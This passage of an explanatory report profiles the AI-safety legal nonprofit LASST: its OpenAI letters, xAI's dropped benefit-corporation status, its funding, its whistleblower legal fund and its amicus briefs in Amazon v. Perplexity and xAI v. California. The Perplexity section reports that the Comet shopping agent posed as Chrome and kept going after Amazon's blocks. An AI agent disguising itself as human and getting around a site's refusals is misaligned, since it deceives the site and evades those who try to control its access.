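The attorneys general may well have reached the same result without help. Jennings had filed an amicus brief in Musk's case around the turn of the year, months before the first letter, and made clear that she could go to court to stop the restructuring. Bonta's office was reportedly investigating by January. Both could demand internal documents and were hearing from other critics, including more than 50 California nonprofits. Not For Private Gain seems likely to have helped shape the safety terms, but there is no direct evidence from either office, and LASST was only one of several groups behind the letters.

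### Musk and the xAI records

OpenAI tried to link its critics to Musk. In the May 15 letter to Bonta, its lawyers wrote that the critics' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall." The lawyers were responding to the other group of California nonprofits, but Not For Private Gain also replied. It told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had received no money from Musk or any other competitor.

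OpenAI had reason to question Musk's motives. Bonta's office had refused to let him sue on California's behalf, partly because he seemed to have a personal financial interest through xAI. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* calls his suit part of a campaign of harassment meant to help xAI. LASST had worked on a brief in that suit, but agreeing with one of Musk's legal arguments is very different from working for him, and Whitmer called him "a terrible champion of the people these days." When Whitmer spoke in November 2025, the case had not gone to trial, and Musk's lawyer had said that he would keep challenging the restructuring.

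LASST next disclosed that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation, which CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk had set up the company in Nevada in 2023 with a formal commitment to benefit society, CNBC's Lora Kolodny wrote in a passage quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*. State records showed that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The disclosure was awkward for Musk because xAI had dropped the status within months of his suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

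LASST had found the filings, according to a summary of the CNBC story on Dailymotion, and accused xAI of using its public benefit corporation status for publicity before abandoning it. Few people seem to have noticed the change. Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings in May 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers did the same in the letter that accused critics of echoing OpenAI's competitors.

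It is unclear how much the public lost. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada requires such companies to have an outsider assess their social impact every year and to publish a report, but experts told CNBC that xAI had never published one. The episode is more useful as support for what the coalition had said about OpenAI. xAI made a public commitment, apparently failed to report on it and then dropped it, and the news came out more than a year later. However, Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, and OpenAI now has obligations that xAI never had, such as giving the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it changes its PBC's mission.

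## Staff, funding, the whistleblower fund and LASST's stated role, 2025 to 2026

Whitmer's old firm represented LASST in both of its pathogen cases. By July 2026, LASST had a staff lawyer who could sign a brief himself. He is Ben Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, who used to work in the Federal Trade Commission's technology enforcement division, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ben Rashkovich*.

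Whitmer was still president and chief executive in March 2026. A LASST job advertisement from that January also mentions a programs director and an operations director, without naming them. The programs director may be Vivian Dong, who helped write the second letter about OpenAI. Amber Scorah was handling press inquiries by July.

LASST advertised the job as mid-level and sought a lawyer with at least three years of litigation or other court experience. The new lawyer would work on both AI and biotechnology, developing lawsuits and amicus briefs, writing regulatory comments, filing public records requests, advising like-minded organizations and giving media interviews. It is unclear whether Rashkovich took this job.

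The salary was $150,000 to $180,000. With $800 a month toward health insurance and a retirement contribution of up to 5%, the lawyer would cost about $167,000 to $199,000 a year before payroll taxes. That is roughly twice what LASST seems to have spent in 2024.

Neither the advertisement nor LASST's July press release names any board members or advisers. Charities have to list their directors on Form 990, so the names should be in LASST's tax returns. The two unpaid officers in the summary of its 2024 return may be board members.

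### Funding after 2024

Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* lists a 2025 grant of $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The total is $100,000 plus $50,000 in matching funds. Donors usually pay matching funds only as a charity raises money from other people, so LASST may have received less than $150,000. Even the full amount would not have covered the cost of the new lawyer for a year.

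Small gifts seem to make up little of LASST's funding. A supporter's fundraiser on LASST's donation page had raised $490 from five people for LASST and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It is unclear who gave most of the $756,000 LASST took in during 2024, or how much it has raised since.

Critics questioned donors' motives after LASST and Encode filed a brief against the AI company Perplexity, according to *Nonprofits Support AI Agent Identity Rules in Amazon Clash*, a blog post by AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications. Both groups had received Survival and Flourishing Fund grants. The post offers no evidence that a donor influenced the brief. In a later case, LASST told the court that only the groups and people behind its brief, their members and their lawyers had paid for it. That statement doesn't show who pays LASST's salaries.

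### The whistleblower fund

LASST also has an AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund, which makes grants to people who face legal costs because they reported, or want to report, safety problems with AI systems. The fund gives priority to problems with the most advanced systems.

According to AIWI, an engineer at an American AI company who believes that her managers have hidden a failed safety test can approach the fund before, during or after going public. If she has a lawyer, the lawyer should make contact. Otherwise she should open a new encrypted email account and avoid her employer's devices and networks. Her first message should contain only a very general description of the problem, a way to reach her and the times when she can talk. It should leave out anything that might breach her duty of confidentiality to her employer, and any material that might be classified or illegal to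 possess.

The fund's own lawyers can then advise her for free, and attorney-client privilege generally protects those conversations. They can also help her find another lawyer and the money to pay for one. She can apply for a grant without proving that she needs it. Former employees, contractors and other insiders can apply on the same terms. Journalists, relatives and others who support a whistleblower can apply too, but the fund considers their finances. All applicants' legal problems and expenses must be in the United States.

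A grant can pay for advice on going public or reporting to the authorities, for lawsuits, for defense against retaliation and for technical experts whose work relates to the legal case. It can't pay for living expenses, personal security, mental health care, public relations or help finding a new job. The fund prefers to pay costs after the applicant has incurred them, but it can pay in advance if necessary. It refuses to help anyone who obtained information illegally, for example by hacking. In its guide to such funds, AIWI warns that the funds choose their own cases and set the size of each grant, but a whistleblower may be able to get money from more than one.

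Whitmer wrote in his 2022 post about FTX that even a blameless witness can face large legal bills, and the fund addresses that problem. It covers subpoenas and other demands for evidence "regardless of source or form." It does not cover rent, though an engineer who has just lost her salary may need rent money more urgently than a lawyer.

Funding impact litigation can also create a conflict between LASST's interests and the whistleblower's. A fired engineer might do best with a quiet settlement, while LASST would gain more from a public ruling that protects later whistleblowers. The engineer's lawyer must put her interests first no matter who pays, but the fund decides which costs it will cover.

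It is also unclear how many people the fund could help. Jason, the lawyer who commented on Whitmer's FTX post, guessed that discovery costs a newly targeted third party $10,000 to $100,000. At the top of that range, everything LASST owned at the end of 2024 would have covered fewer than seven people. AIWI does not give the fund's size or the number of grants it has made.

Public directories differ on whether the fund is still open. Civic Tech Field Guide's entry *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last modified on April 3, 2026, marks it as inactive, while AIWI still listed it as open in July. AIWI is more likely to be right because it specializes in helping AI whistleblowers and gives detailed instructions for applying, whereas Civic Tech Field Guide doesn't explain why it marks the fund as inactive. But AIWI's page could also be out of date, so potential whistleblowers should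 confirm with LASST that money is available before relying on it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

When Whitmer spoke at Harvard in March 2026, the Berkman Klein Center credited him with a recent amicus brief in one of the first lawsuits about AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user). The case was almost certainly Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Law360 lists a brief by "Legal Advocates, et al." in that case, and AI CERTs dates it to December 22, 2025.

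Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of an Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon complained that Comet identified itself to websites as Google's Chrome browser, which made the assistant look like a human customer. After technical blocks and a warning letter failed to stop it, Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

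LASST and Encode supported Amazon on one narrow issue, arguing that AI agents should have to identify themselves as non-human because such agents act quickly, autonomously and sometimes unpredictably. In *AI Agents And Identity*, Koetsier writes that the groups considered this essential for security, accountability and trust online, but he sees a tension between what is best for individual users and what may be best for society.

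The argument makes sense as safety policy, because if an agent starts buying the wrong things on thousands of accounts, a website has to know which visitors are agents before it can stop them. Perplexity objected that large marketplaces could use the same information to shut out competitors. That is a real risk here, since Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in one quarter of 2025 and a shopping agent can ignore the ads.

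On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agents out of password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused access, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Her order went well beyond what LASST had argued for, because it covered any software in Comet that could act for a user on other companies' websites, with no apparent exception for agents that identified themselves.

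The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order during Perplexity's appeal. Groups that often defend users' rights online then opposed Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla called Chesney's reading of the law "antithetical to foundational principles of the open internet," according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also opposed it.

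On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It decided that Perplexity had not "accessed" Amazon's computers, since its servers never communicated with them directly. The user did, with the assistant's help. The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, staff attorney Jake Karr welcomed the decision as a win for user control, journalism and research.

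LASST had backed the losing side, but the court did not reject the idea that agents should identify themselves. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open other claims, including tort claims. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that companies like Perplexity could still face contract claims.

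Contracts may suit LASST's purpose better than a criminal law against hacking. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 Amazon changed its agreement with sellers to require automated software to identify itself. But a company's contract applies only to people who accept it, and the company can change the terms whenever its interests change. A general duty for automated software to identify itself would probably have to come from legislators or regulators.

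### Defending California's disclosure law

LASST's next known brief supported the government. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Musk's xAI argued that the law violated its right to free speech and asked a federal judge to block it while its lawsuit continued. The judge refused, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

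LASST filed its brief on July 22, 2026, with 28 other organizations and scholars, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and privacy and child safety groups. The coalition was much broader than the three experts in LASST's first pathogen brief. Rashkovich and a lawyer from an outside firm were counsel on the brief.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts allow the government more room to regulate commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, a government can generally require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement serves a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

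LASST therefore had to show first that a training data summary is commercial speech. This is difficult because commercial speech is usually defined as speech that does no more than propose a sale, and a list of data sources doesn't propose one. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) argues that courts developed this definition for advertisements that companies choose to run, so it fits poorly when a law requires the disclosure. The brief relies on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision involving drug manufacturers, though an application to put that decision on hold was pending when LASST filed.

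LASST then compared the summary to an ingredient label. For example, parents may want to know whether a chatbot's developer trained it on harmful material, and a business may want to know whether it could be sued for using a model. The law doesn't make companies hand over their data or source code. The comparison is good, although a very general summary might not tell a parent much.

The case matters more for its possible effect on other laws than for training data summaries, which have only a loose connection to the catastrophes that LASST was founded to prevent. In its press release, LASST wrote that the decision would be the first by an appeals court on whether such laws are constitutional. It also expected direct consequences for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information. If the Ninth Circuit accepted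 a broad version of xAI's argument, companies could use it against those laws too. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

### The "first impact-litigation nonprofit"

LASST's formal mission has barely changed. In its post about the pathogen project, LASST wrote that it wanted to make advances in science and technology "safer for people and the planet," and it used the same words in the xAI brief, two years after LASST began. Its emphasis changes with the audience. In the January 2026 job advertisement, LASST mentions man-made pandemics and "AI-induced catastrophes." In the xAI brief, it describes itself without mentioning catastrophe and tells the judges that it wants laws that balance innovation with security and public safety.

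The Harvard description made the boldest claim, calling LASST the "first impact-litigation nonprofit" for safe AI. It left out biotechnology and emphasized Whitmer's efforts to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission.

"Impact litigation" is a fair description of LASST's work if it includes supporting other people's lawsuits, though most people would expect a litigation group to have filed its own. LASST has filed or helped write briefs in at least five cases: two about pathogens, Musk's suit against OpenAI, Amazon's suit against Perplexity and xAI's suit against California. Its account of its work also includes public records requests, research and the OpenAI letters, but no lawsuits of its own.

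The word "first" is harder to defend, because another nonprofit, Tech Justice Law, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its co-founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia in the fall of 2024, the year Whitmer founded LASST. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* calls this the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company and describes the group's purpose as making AI products "safe by design." Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* says that it too helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. LASST follows the Garcia case because it may set a precedent on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

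Those groups mostly sue over harm to individual users, while LASST works on catastrophic risk. Under a definition limited to catastrophic risk, LASST may well have been first. But the Harvard description doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and LASST isn't dedicated only to AI either.

LASST's combination of methods sets it apart more than its claim to be first does. LawAI concentrates on research and training, and its alumni have gone on to senior jobs in government, AI companies and universities. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, campaigns for AI policies and has worked with LASST on the Musk, Perplexity and xAI briefs. The Midas Project puts public pressure on companies. LASST has done some of each, but its particular skill is turning safety concerns into arguments that a judge or an attorney general can act on.
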